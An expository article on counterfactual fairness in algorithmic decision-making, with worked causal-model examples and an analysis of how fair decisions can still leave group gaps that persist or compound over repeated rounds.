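# Counterfactual fairness over long horizons: why a criterion that holds in the short term can fail as inequalities compound

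## What does counterfactual fairness require of a decision?

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging decisions that rest on algorithmic predictions, such as whether to grant a loan, admit a student or release a prisoner. A decision about a person meets the criterion if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, for example if a Black applicant had been white or a woman had been a man. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion for machine-learning predictions. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) developed a way to come close to meeting it in systems that make repeated decisions about the same patient.

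Protected attributes, such as race and sex, are characteristics that should not disadvantage a person. Most earlier tests of fairness compared statistics across groups defined by these attributes. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions. Equalised odds requires that people with the same true outcome get a given prediction at the same rate in every group, and calibration requires that a given prediction correspond to the same actual risk in every group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) recounts how equalised odds and calibration conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a released prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was calibrated. Other researchers then proved that no score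 can satisfy both criteria except in special cases such as perfect prediction. All of these tests use only the observed statistics, whereas counterfactual fairness depends on what produced them and so requires a causal model.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations that define each observed variable in terms of its causes. Some of these causes are observed, and the rest are background variables, written U, which the model does not explain. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and a variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

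Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example with only two observed variables, inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, and an auditor suspects that nationality affects income:

$$N \rightarrow I \leftarrow U_I, \qquad I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I$$

Here N is 1 for a local and 0 for an immigrant, I is income on a scale from 0 to 1, and U_I is everything else that affects a person's income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. The calculation of what he would have earned as an immigrant goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and has three steps.

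1. *Abduction*: infer the background variables from the observed facts. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U_I, Bob's U_I is 0.2.
2. *Action*: set the protected attribute to the other value from outside the model, overriding whatever normally determines it. This is an intervention, written do(N = 0).
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything downstream with the same background variables. Bob's income becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

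The authority's software gave Bob a fraud probability of 0.2. To be counterfactually fair to him, it must also give 0.2 for an immigrant with an income of 0.7. In larger models, the observed facts seldom determine U exactly, so abduction usually gives a probability distribution over U's possible values, and the last step gives a distribution over outcomes.

Income is a mediator in this example because nationality affects income, which affects the fraud score. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) contains a criminal justice example, a graph for a recidivism score. In that graph, race is the protected attribute, prior criminal record is the mediator, and birthplace is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two other variables.

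### The definition

Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other observed attributes and Ŷ for the prediction. Let e stand for the facts on record about one person: the value a of the protected attribute and the values of everything in X. Let Ŷ_a(U) be the prediction that results from setting A to a while leaving the background variables as they are. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, whatever the record e,

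$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid e) = P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid e)$$

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the protected attribute. In words: take what we know about this person, work out what it implies about the background variables, and make the prediction. Then switch the protected attribute, let all its effects change, and predict again. Each possible prediction must be equally probable both times.

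Both sides of the equation condition on the same facts, so the definition compares one person, or people with identical records, across two worlds. Only U stays fixed between the worlds. The attributes in X change wherever A affects them, as Bob's income did. The definition assumes that race can be a cause in the sense this comparison requires, though some scholars doubt that it can.

The formula applies to predictions, but a bank or a court has to make decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) restates it for decisions. Among applicants of the same race with the same test score, a college must admit the same share as it would have admitted had their race been different.

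### The law school example

Kusner and colleagues illustrated the criterion with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. A school wants to predict an applicant's first-year grades from their undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam, but race and sex may have affected both.

Some invented coefficients show what the criterion does here. Leave sex aside, let R = 1 mark a disadvantaged racial group, and suppose that

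$$\text{GPA} = 3.2 - 0.3R + \varepsilon_G, \qquad \text{LSAT} = 36 - 5R + \varepsilon_L$$

where the two ε terms are background variables. A student with R = 1 has a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 34. Abduction gives ε_G = 0.2 and ε_L = 3: she did better than the equations lead one to expect for her group. With R set to 0 and the same ε terms, her GPA would have been 3.4 and her LSAT score 39.

We can predict her first-year grade in two ways, on a scale where 0 is average. One uses the raw scores, 0.4 × (GPA − 3.2) + 0.04 × (LSAT − 36). The other uses only the background terms, 0.4ε_G + 0.04ε_L.

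| | GPA | LSAT | Prediction from raw scores | Prediction from background terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world (R = 1) | 3.1 | 34 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Counterfactual world (R = 0) | 3.4 | 39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The raw-score prediction moves with her race, although race appears nowhere in its formula. The prediction from background terms stays put.

Counterfactual fairness can therefore require different predictions for students with the same transcript. A second student with R = 0 and the same transcript as the first, 3.1 and 34, has background terms of −0.1 and −2, so his fair prediction is −0.12, compared with 0.20 for the first student. Anyone who thinks that equal transcripts deserve equal predictions will call that unequal treatment. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) defends it. Ricardo Silva, one of the criterion's four originators,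 considers two applicants with the same score, one of whom earned it with a severe disability. If the disability can only have lowered the score, a sensible counterfactually fair predictor rates that applicant at least as high as the other, and Silva takes this to be the criterion's purpose.

Kusner and colleagues could find no input in the real data that was unaffected by race and sex, so they had to postulate one. In one version they assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", that drives both scores and the first-year grade. In another they used error terms like the ε's above. Both versions were somewhat less accurate. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all inputs, 0.894 with race and sex removed, 0.918 with the error terms, and 0.929 with inferred knowledge. They also simulated students from their fitted model with race or sex switched. Predictions from the two unfair models shifted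 with race but barely with sex, because sex had little effect on either score in the fitted model. The simulation assumes that the causal model is correct, so it can't be used to test that model.

### Why deleting the attribute does not work

The background terms pass because an intervention on A can change only A and its descendants. Every other variable has the same value in both worlds, and so does any function of those variables. Kusner and colleagues state in a lemma that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants of the protected attribute. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a predictor that uses descendants can also be counterfactually fair if their dependence on A cancels out.

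Deleting A from the inputs leaves its descendants in place. Kusner and colleagues show what follows with a car insurer. Aggressive driving U causes accidents Y and also a taste for red cars X. Members of one racial group A prefer red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else:

$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U$$

An insurer that ignores race and fits a linear regression of Y on X predicts λX, where λ is not zero because red cars are correlated with accidents. Changing a driver's race from 0 to 1 changes the predicted risk by λα. If α, β and γ are all 1 and A and U have equal variance, λ is one half, so the insurer charges a driver in the red-car group for half a unit of aggression that the driver does not have.

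If the insurer includes race in the regression, the fitted prediction becomes (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. Substituting the equation for X reduces this to γU, which does not depend on race. Including race lets the regression subtract the effect of race on X. So in this world the insurer has to use race for its predictions to be counterfactually fair.

Adding the protected attribute to the inputs does not always make a predictor counterfactually fair either. Kusner and colleagues show this with a second example, about arrests, whose causal graph differs from the first by one arrow. Historical segregation affects which neighbourhood X a person lives in, and the neighbourhood now directly affects the chance of arrest Y because police patrol some places more heavily. A regression on X and race A then keeps a term that depends on race, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Whether a given set of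 inputs is acceptable depends on the causal graph.

### Populations and persons

Why bother with individual counterfactuals, when one could ask for something easier to check? The obvious candidate is interventional: require that

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a'))$$

so that predictions have the same distribution across the population whichever value everyone receives. Experiments can at least approach this. Researchers who put randomly chosen names on job applications intervene on perceived race, and they need no theory about what would have happened to any single applicant.

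The weakness is that the requirement constrains only the population as a whole. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme example in which U is the result of a fair coin toss for each person, and the predictor returns A when U = 1 and 1 − A when U = 0. Whether everyone is put in group 1 or group 0, half of them get the favourable prediction, so the interventional requirement holds. Yet every person's prediction reverses when that person's group changes.

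Comparing only people with the same X can still show a disparity when a predictor is counterfactually fair. Suppose X = A + U and the predictor is λU, which is counterfactually fair because U is not a descendant of A. Among people with X = x, those with A = a have U = x − a and those with A = a′ have U = x − a′, so their predictions differ by λ(a′ − a). This difference arises because the comparison matches different people who share a value of X, although a person's X would generally change if their group had been different.

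The individual comparison always depends on a causal model, though, and anyone who rejects the model can reject the verdict of fairness. No experiment can place one person in both groups, and Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even experimental data. They advise treating any such model as provisional. Often even the causal graph is uncertain: Valério and colleagues note that ten variables admit about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different graphs. In a test on synthetic data, they used an algorithm to propose graphs and measured how much a logistic regression's scores for counterfactual individuals varied from one graph to the next. The average variance was 0.0126 when the algorithm had no outside guidance, and 0.0006 when the researchers specified that the protected attribute comes before the other variables. This small amount of causal knowledge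 greatly reduced the variance, but the problem had only three variables and a known answer.

### Forbidding only some causal routes

The 2017 definition counts every causal path from the protected attribute to the prediction as unfair. Graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973 is the standard example of why one might want a less strict requirement. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that, of 12,763 applicants, the university admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women. But the rates did not differ significantly within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Sex therefore affected admission through the choice of department, and there was little evidence of a direct effect.

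*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) proposes that a decision need only match the one a person would have received had their protected attribute been different along the unfair causal paths. The modeller lists the unfair paths and changes the attribute's value only along those. Kusner and colleagues had earlier sketched a similar variant in an appendix.

In an example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race A affects educational opportunities E, which affect both college preparation M and the test score T. Preparation also affects the test score. An admissions committee sees race and the test score and makes a decision D. Suppose the committee accepts that race may influence decisions through real preparation but wants to block the route A → E → T → D, which might reflect access to test coaching. We first compute opportunities and preparation with race at its actual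 value, then compute opportunities again with race switched. We put the switched opportunities and the actual preparation into the equation for the test score, and give the committee that score together with the applicant's actual race. The committee's decisions satisfy the path-specific criterion if this substitution leaves the expected decision unchanged.

Chiappa and Gillam build a predictor that meets the criterion by correcting the affected mediators instead of discarding them, which keeps the other information those mediators contain about the person. In a linear model, they subtract from each mediator the amount that the protected attribute contributed over a forbidden link, then use the corrected value in the rest of the calculation.

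Someone still has to choose which routes to forbid, and people disagree even about Berkeley. Chiappa and Gillam regard the effect of sex through department choice as not unfair. Loftus and colleagues point out that the statisticians who first analysed the case blamed socialisation and education for steering women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, so one can still judge the outcome unfair and attribute the unfairness to an earlier cause. Bhadane and colleagues raise a factual difficulty by reviving the statistician William Kruskal's objection that comparing men and women within departments can mislead if some hidden factor affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Most later treatments of the case assume that no such factor exists.

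### Is it just demographic parity?

If the protected attribute is independent of the background variables, a predictor built from background variables alone gives every group the same distribution of predictions. This is demographic parity, a much simpler criterion that needs no causal model. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. They present theorems that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can become counterfactually fair after a trivial modification.

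The problem is the modification. Rosenblatt and Witter take the output of the predictor that satisfies parity, declare it to be the background variable, and define a new predictor that returns it unchanged. Nilforoshan and colleagues had already shown that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge this but reply that in their setting the analyst may choose the model.

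Silva objects that background variables are supposed to be actual causes, which nobody can create by relabelling an output. In his counterexample, each person's score is their distance above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation. If test results are normally distributed, both groups have identical distributions of scores, so parity holds. But whether the score is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the results people get and the results they would have got in the other group. Suppose a woman stands one standard deviation above her group's average. If the correlation is 1, she would stand equally far above average in the other group, and the score is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, her expected place there is only half a standard deviation above average, and the criterion fails. The correlation cannot be determined from data,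 because nobody observes both results for the same person.

Counterfactual fairness also implies parity only under certain conditions. Suppose a modeller protects a child's race but not the mother's. The mother's race is a cause of the child's, not a descendant of it, so a predictor can use it and make sharply different predictions for different racial groups while still satisfying the formula. Kusner and colleagues say the fault would then lie in the choice of protected attributes. The path-specific variant allows disparities more openly. If it permits sex to affect admission through department choice, it is compatible with Berkeley's unequal admission rates.

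Silva is right about the logic, and the word "basically" in Rosenblatt and Witter's title overstates what they prove. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats their claimed equivalence as established. Counterfactually fair predictors do equalise predictions across groups when the protected attribute shares no causes with the rest of the model and the data determine the background variables, as applied work often assumes. Parity can therefore serve as a check on those assumptions. Rosenblatt and Witter ran such a check on the law school data. Predictions from inferred knowledge showed no detectable difference between groups (p = 0.951), while predictions from the error terms differed strongly (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). The error terms would be independent of race and sex if the additive equations were correct, so the most likely explanation,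 and the one closest to Silva's, is that the equations did not fit in Rosenblatt and Witter's implementation.

### What the formula leaves out

The definition constrains only the prediction Ŷ and has no term for what happens to the person after a bank, a college or a court acts. When a reviewer of the 2017 paper raised this point, Kusner and colleagues responded in an appendix with the example of banks that lend to business owners regardless of gender. Although the loans are fair, women's businesses may still do worse if customers avoid them. Kusner and colleagues hoped that fair lending would weaken such habits over time, but they did not model this effect, and Loftus and colleagues disclaim any formal result of that kind.

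Satisfying a causal fairness criterion does not guarantee good consequences either. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for policies that satisfy the common causal criteria, there is almost always an available alternative that everyone who values both academic success and diversity would prefer. In their admissions example, the constrained college has fewer graduates and a less diverse class than it could have had.

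In the law school model of Kusner and colleagues, race appears in the equations for GPA, LSAT and the first-year grade itself. Suppose its coefficient in the grade equation is −0.3. The school predicts 0.20 for the student with R = 1, the same as if R had been 0, and would admit her in either case. Her first-year grade is then 0.3 lower than it would have been in the other group. Lookahead counterfactual fairness, a later criterion, would count that difference, but the school has treated her fairly under the 2017 definition, which does not count it.

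## Why can equal decisions lead to unequal later outcomes?

The same decision can affect a person differently in the actual and counterfactual worlds because their circumstances can differ between the two. In *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) give the example of a loan applicant who is able to repay. If he had belonged to another group, he would not have been able to. Counterfactual fairness requires the bank to lend with the same probability in both worlds. If it lends in both, the loan helps him in the actual world, where he repays it, but in the counterfactual world he defaults and his credit score falls.

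The mechanism goes back to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). In its simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ), which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. Suppose an applicant has a score of 640 and repays with probability 0.9, while his counterfactual self has a score of 600 and repays with probability 0.5. If the bank lends to both, their expected scores become 692.5 and 562.5, and the gap grows from 40 points to 130.

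Refusing the applicant in both worlds would also satisfy counterfactual fairness. In this model a refusal leaves scores unchanged on average, so the gap would stay at 40, but the applicant would miss a loan that would have helped him. To lend only where lending helps, the bank has to decide differently in the two worlds. The defaulter in this example is imaginary, but some real applicants from the other group would also default on a loan that their counterfactual selves would repay.

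Liu and colleagues studied group fairness criteria by simulating lending with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity made it lend to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. A bank that only maximised profit did not cause this harm, because it lent only to applicants whose repayment probability was at least about 0.8, well above the borrower's break-even point of two thirds. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and even demographic parity did no harm. So whether lending to groups at equal rates hurts one of them depends on how the lender's costs compare with the borrower's.

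Giving more weight to group fairness can also benefit the lender over time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) compare lending policies by the populations they produce and find conditions under which this happens. If fairness means reducing the burden on the worst-off group, the main condition is that a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point would cost the lender less later if accepted now than if rejected. But they warn that a lender whose loss counts only wrong decisions can also gain when borrowers become less qualified, because rejecting an applicant who has become less able to repay is less likely to be a mistake.

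### A criterion for the later outcome

To bring such effects into the definition, Zuo and colleagues add an *individual response*. This is a function r that takes a person's background variables, observed variables and prediction, and returns the background and observed variables the person will have afterwards. A prime marks these later values here, so Y′ is the later outcome, and ǎ now stands for the other value of the protected attribute. A predictor satisfies lookahead counterfactual fairness under the response r if, for every record and every outcome y,

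$$P(Y'_{a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(Y'_{\check a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

The equation has the same form as the 2017 definition, with the later outcome in place of the prediction. Y is the attribute of the person that the predictor estimates, such as the ability to repay. The criterion always depends on r, so a predictor that meets it under one assumption about how people react may fail it under another.

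### A worked example

Zuo and colleagues show with a small model that the two criteria can conflict. The protected attribute A is −1 or 1, each for half of the population, and two background variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$X = U_1, \qquad Y = U_2 + X + A$$

The predictor is Ŷ = U₁ + U₂. It uses only background variables, so it is counterfactually fair, and no other predictor of that kind is more accurate. People then respond by working on whatever raises their prediction. Each background variable moves by the slope of the prediction in that variable, which is 1 for both:

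$$U_1' = U_1 + 1, \qquad U_2' = U_2 + 1, \qquad Y' = U_2' + U_1' + A = Y + 2$$

A woman with A = −1, U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = −0.1 has an outcome of −0.1 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.8. With A = 1, her outcome would have been 1.2. Her prediction is 0.2 in both cases, and she makes the same effort in both. Her later outcome is therefore 1.2 in the actual world and 3.2 in the counterfactual one, which violates the lookahead criterion.

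The gap was 2 before the prediction and is still 2 afterwards, because the prediction affected both versions of her equally and left the old effect of A in place. In the loan case, the gap grew because the effect of the loan depended on the ability to repay, which differed between the worlds.

The published example mistakenly gives the later outcome as the single value a + x + 2. The record (x and a) doesn't determine U₂, so the later outcome is actually spread around that value, from x to x + 2 if A is −1 and from x + 2 to x + 4 if A is 1. The distributions therefore still differ.

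### When must a counterfactually fair predictor fail?

A theorem in the same paper generalises the example. Suppose the response changes only the background variables and depends only on those variables and the prediction: U′ = r(U, Ŷ). Suppose also that the present outcome Y has different distributions in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Then, according to the theorem, every counterfactually fair predictor violates lookahead counterfactual fairness.

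The background variables are the same in both worlds by construction, and the prediction is the same because it is fair, so the response produces the same U′ in both. The later outcome can still differ because it also depends on A, which differs between the worlds. It equals f(U′, A), where f is the equation for the outcome.

As stated, though, the theorem is false. Let the outcome have a ceiling:

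$$Y = \min(U + A,\ 1)$$

Here A is 0 or 1, and U lies between 0 and just below 1 and is recorded as X. With A = 1 everyone is at the ceiling, while with A = 0 the outcome is U, so the two worlds differ for every person. Under the counterfactually fair predictor Ŷ = U, people respond as before, which raises U by 1. Everyone then reaches the ceiling in both worlds, and the gap disappears. This predictor satisfies both criteria even though all the theorem's conditions hold. Ceilings like this are common in practice because many outcomes, such as graduating or repaying a loan, either happen or don't.

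The last step of the proof in the appendix is wrong. It infers that f(U′, a) and f(U′, ǎ) have different distributions because f(U, a) and f(U, ǎ) do. This does not follow, because the response can move people to values of U where A no longer affects the outcome. The proof needs the further condition that A still affects the distribution of outcomes after the response. This condition holds if one value of A gives a strictly better outcome than the other at every value of U that people can reach, and if the predictor uses only background variables. The worked example meets the condition, as does any model in which A adds a fixed amount to the outcome. The proof also assumes that the prediction is the same under both values of A for each value of U, whereas the definition requires only equal distributions given the record.

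Even where the theorem holds, whether the gap grows depends on the shape of f. If A adds a fixed amount to Y, an equal change in U leaves the gap as it was. If returns diminish, an equal increase in U narrows the gap, and if returns increase, it widens the gap. For example, with Y = (U + A)², the outcomes for A = 0 and A = 1 are 1 and 4 when U = 1, and 4 and 9 when U = 2, so the gap grows from 3 to 5.

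The loan case does not fit the form of response that the theorem assumes, at least if one background variable raises the credit score in both worlds. An equal change in that variable would raise both scores or lower both, so it could not help one borrower and harm the other. The general definition of a response can include the loan case because it lets the response depend on observed variables.

### Equal outcomes through unequal predictions

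For linear models, Zuo and colleagues construct a predictor that closes the gap. Each feature depends on its own background variable and on A, and the outcome depends on the features and one more background variable:

$$X_i = \alpha_i U_i + \beta_i A, \qquad Y = \sum_i w_i X_i + \gamma U_Y$$

People move each background variable by η times the slope of the prediction in that variable. The number η measures how much effort they can afford. Write Y̌ for the outcome a person would have had in the other group. The repaired predictor is

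$$g = p_1 \check Y^2 + p_2 \check Y + p_3 + h(U)$$

where p₂, p₃ and the function h are free and can serve accuracy. Only p₁ matters for the gap.

To see why, follow one person's response. Raising U_i by one unit raises both Y and Y̌ by w_iα_i, since A enters only as an added amount. By the chain rule, the part of g that contains Y̌ has slope (2p₁Y̌ + p₂)w_iα_i in U_i. The person moves U_i by η times this slope, and each unit of movement adds another w_iα_i to the outcome. The same holds for U_Y with γ in place of w_iα_i. Adding everything up gives

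$$Y' = Y + \eta K (2p_1 \check Y + p_2) + \eta H, \qquad K = \lVert w \odot \alpha \rVert^2 + \gamma^2$$

K is the sum of the squared effects of the background variables on the outcome, and H is the contribution of h, which is the same in both worlds. For the counterfactual self, Y and Y̌ trade places:

$$\check Y' = \check Y + \eta K (2p_1 Y + p_2) + \eta H$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

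$$Y' - \check Y' = (Y - \check Y)(1 - 2 p_1 \eta K)$$

The later gap is the old gap times a constant, and p₁ = 1/(2ηK) makes that constant zero. Any p₁ between 0 and 1/(ηK) shrinks the gap. Zuo and colleagues call this weaker property relaxed lookahead counterfactual fairness and prove that it can also be achieved in some nonlinear models. They also adapt the repair to a path-specific version that counts only effects along chosen causal paths.

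The repair rewards effort more in the world where the person is worse off. In that world Y̌ is the higher of the two outcomes, so the prediction rises more steeply with effort and the person makes more effort. In the worked example K is 2 and η is 1, so p₁ must be 1/4. With p₂ = 1 and the other terms zero, the woman with A = −1 fares as follows.

| | Outcome now | Fair prediction | Later outcome | Repaired prediction | Later outcome |
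|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world (A = −1) | −0.8 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.56 | 2.4 |
| Counterfactual world (A = 1) | 1.2 | 0.20 | 3.2 | −0.64 | 2.4 |

Her later outcomes are now equal, but her predictions are 1.56 and −0.64, so the repaired predictor no longer meets the original criterion. In general, the two predictions differ by (Y̌ − Y)(p₁(Y + Y̌) + p₂), which is zero only by coincidence once Y and Y̌ differ. No other design avoids this in the linear model. A predictor that depends on background variables alone shifts the outcomes of both versions of a person by the same amount, which leaves the gap created by A unchanged, so equal later outcomes require unequal predictions.

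Equality can also come from making people worse off. If p₂ is 0 in the example, both later outcomes are 0.4, and the better-off self falls from 1.2 to that level. This result and the one in the table satisfy the lookahead criterion equally well.

Kusner, Russell and colleagues (2019), the same four researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, chose a different rule for later outcomes in *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact*. They distinguish predictions, which the decision-maker fully controls, from impacts, which also depend on the rest of society. Their rule limits "counterfactual privilege", so a person's expected benefit may not exceed what it would have been with another race by more than a set amount. They rejected limiting the difference in both directions, as equality of later outcomes does, because a two-sided limit can rule out a decision that helps a disadvantaged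 person if that person would have gained even more in another group.

One study applied the one-sided rule to a simulated choice of which 25 of 345 New York high schools should get a calculus course to encourage more students to take college entrance exams. Without the rule, all but two of the courses went to schools with a white majority. Under a strict limit, the courses went to schools with Black and Hispanic majorities whose predicted benefit came from factors other than race.

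### What the experiments measured

Zuo and colleagues compared three predictors: an unconstrained one, a counterfactually fair one that uses only background variables, and the repaired one. They tested them on 1,000 artificial people generated from a linear model with ten features, and on 21,791 law school records from the survey that the 2017 paper used. The later gap is the average absolute difference between a person's later outcomes in the two worlds. The effort budget η was 10.

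| Predictor | Synthetic data: squared error | Synthetic data: later gap | Law school: squared error | Law school: later gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.036 | 1.296 | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.520 | 1.296 | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Repaired | 0.064 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 0.000 |

The synthetic gap of 1.296 follows from the coefficients in the appendix, because the effect of A on the outcome in this model is the sum of the products w_iβ_i. The unconstrained and fair predictors are both linear, so each shifts outcomes by the same amount in the two worlds and leaves the gap unchanged. The experiment confirms that the code matches the algebra.

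It is more surprising that the repaired predictor is eight times as accurate as the fair one. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to useful information in Y̌. That information is the protected attribute itself, A, because anyone who knows a person's background variables and their outcome in the other group can work out which group they are in. The repaired predictor can therefore use A, which the fair one cannot. The large effort budget also helps, because p₁ shrinks as η grows, and a small quadratic term reduces accuracy only slightly. But a budget of 10 is very large here. With the appendix's coefficients, K is about 0.88, so a predictor that gave every background variable its true weight would raise each outcome by about 8.8, on a scale that originally ran from 0 to 3.73.

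In the law school test, the protected attribute was sex, and students could respond only by changing their inferred knowledge. The gap to be closed was 0.026 on a grade scale from −4 to 4. Race would have been a harder test because it mattered more than sex in the 2017 study. For sex, the full repair was slightly less accurate than the fair predictor. Setting p₁ to half the required value halved the gap to 0.013, with an error of 0.493. The student records were used only to estimate the coefficients. The later grades were calculated from the fitted equations and the assumed response, and nobody observed how students reacted to predictions.

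The published version adds a test on a public loan dataset, with gender as the protected attribute and loan size as the outcome. Zuo and colleagues report a later gap of 11.751 for the unconstrained predictor, 11.792 for the fair one and 0.001 for the repaired one. However, loan size is a doubtful measure of how well the borrower is doing.

Two further simulations used nonlinear models. In one, A takes the values 1 and 2 and multiplies the features, so that X_i = A(α_iU_i + β_i). The later gap was 17.480 for the unconstrained predictor and 11.193 for the counterfactually fair one, which Zuo and colleagues count as an improvement of 35.9%. This percentage compares the two predictors, although the paper defines improvement relative to the starting gap. If the background variables follow the same distribution as in the first experiment, the coefficients imply a starting gap of about 2.2, which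 would mean that the gap grew fivefold under the fair predictor. It would have grown because the same effort moves the features twice as far when A is 2. Equal predictions and equal effort can therefore widen a gap in a single step if effort has a larger effect for one group than for another.

The repair closed the gap completely in that model. In the other model, where returns to effort diminish, it cut the later gap from 0.932 under the fair predictor to 0.124 but raised the squared error from 0.329 to 5.298.

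### What the assumed response leaves out

All of these results assume that people move along the slope of the predictor. To do this, people must know how the prediction depends on their background variables, some of which nobody has measured, and be able to change those variables. The results also treat all effort as real improvement. A student who learns how to take the test but not the subject would raise the prediction without changing the outcome.

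The designer also needs the right value of η for the repair to work. If the designer sets p₁ for a budget η and people's true budget is η*, the gap is multiplied by 1 − η*/η. If people respond half as strongly as expected, half of the gap remains. If they respond twice as strongly, the gap is as large as it was originally but with the groups reversed, and an even stronger response makes it larger than the original.

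The assumption fits yes-or-no decisions badly. If a bank approves everyone above a cutoff, its decision rule has zero slope everywhere except at the cutoff, so the model predicts that nobody will make an effort. But real applicants just below the cutoff have good reason to try. The distance to the cutoff matters to them, and *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) shows that counterfactual fairness does not equalise this distance. In its example, X = (2 − A)U, and the decision is favourable when X is positive. X has the same sign as U whether A is 0 or 1, so the decision is counterfactually fair. But someone with U = −0.5, who is rejected in either case, has to raise X by 1 if A is 0 and by only 0.5 if A is 1.

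The response in the repair theorem also leaves out the direct effects of a decision. A loan brings money and debt whether or not the borrower tries to improve a score, which is how the gap opened in the first example. Other people react to decisions too. Kusner and colleagues describe a housing subsidy that lets one person move to a better-connected neighbourhood. Others follow, property prices fall in the old neighbourhood, and a neighbour who received no subsidy is worse off because of a decision about someone else.

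## When do gaps grow, level off or fade as decisions repeat?

The examples so far covered a single decision, but people apply for loans, jobs and school places repeatedly. Over many rounds, the size of a gap depends on how much of it carries over from each round to the next and how much new disadvantage is added in between.

Let S be a person's standing, meaning whatever they bring to the next decision, such as a credit score or a skill. Let Š be the standing they would have had in a disadvantaged group. In each period a share ρ of the old standing carries over, and a decision adds an amount D. (In the loan example above, ρ was a probability of repayment. From here on it is this share.) In the disadvantaged group, the surroundings also take away an amount c, for instance because customers avoid the person's business:

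$$S(t+1) = \rho S(t) + D(t), \qquad \check S(t+1) = \rho \check S(t) + D(t) - c$$

Every decision is counterfactually fair, so D is the same in both equations. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{gap}(t+1) = \rho \cdot \text{gap}(t) + c$$

The decision has dropped out, so fair decisions neither open nor close the gap in this model. If ρ is below 1, the gap settles at c/(1 − ρ), where the amount that fades each period equals the amount the surroundings add. With c = 1 and no initial gap, the gap develops as follows.

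| Share carried forward | After 1 period | After 2 | After 12 | After 24 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | levels off at 2 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 9.2 | levels off at 10 |
| ρ = 1 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 24 | grows by 1 each period |
| ρ = 1.05 | 1 | 2.05 | 15.9 | 44.5 | grows ever faster |

A reviewer who looks only at the first period finds a fair decision and a gap of 1 in every row, because there was no earlier gap to carry forward. If the reviewer concludes that the gap will stay at 1, the forecast is too low, since the gap approaches 2 with ρ = 0.5 and 10 with ρ = 0.9, and grows without limit with ρ = 1.05. If the reviewer expects the gap to grow by 1 each period, the forecast for period twelve is 12, while the true gap is about 2 with ρ = 0.5, 7.2 with ρ = 0.9 and 16 with ρ = 1.05.

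### Accumulation and compounding

The gap changes by c + (ρ − 1) × gap in each period. The first term is accumulation, the new disadvantage added regardless of the current gap. The second term is compounding when ρ is above 1, because the existing gap then adds to itself. When ρ is below 1, this term is negative and the existing gap fades.

Accumulation and compounding can both contribute to the same growing gap. With ρ = 1.05, accumulation accounts for 12 of the 15.9 units after twelve periods and compounding for 3.9. By period 24, compounding accounts for 20.5 of 44.5. So a gap that has grown for years may have compounded little or not at all. With ρ = 0.9, for example, it grows in every period without compounding.

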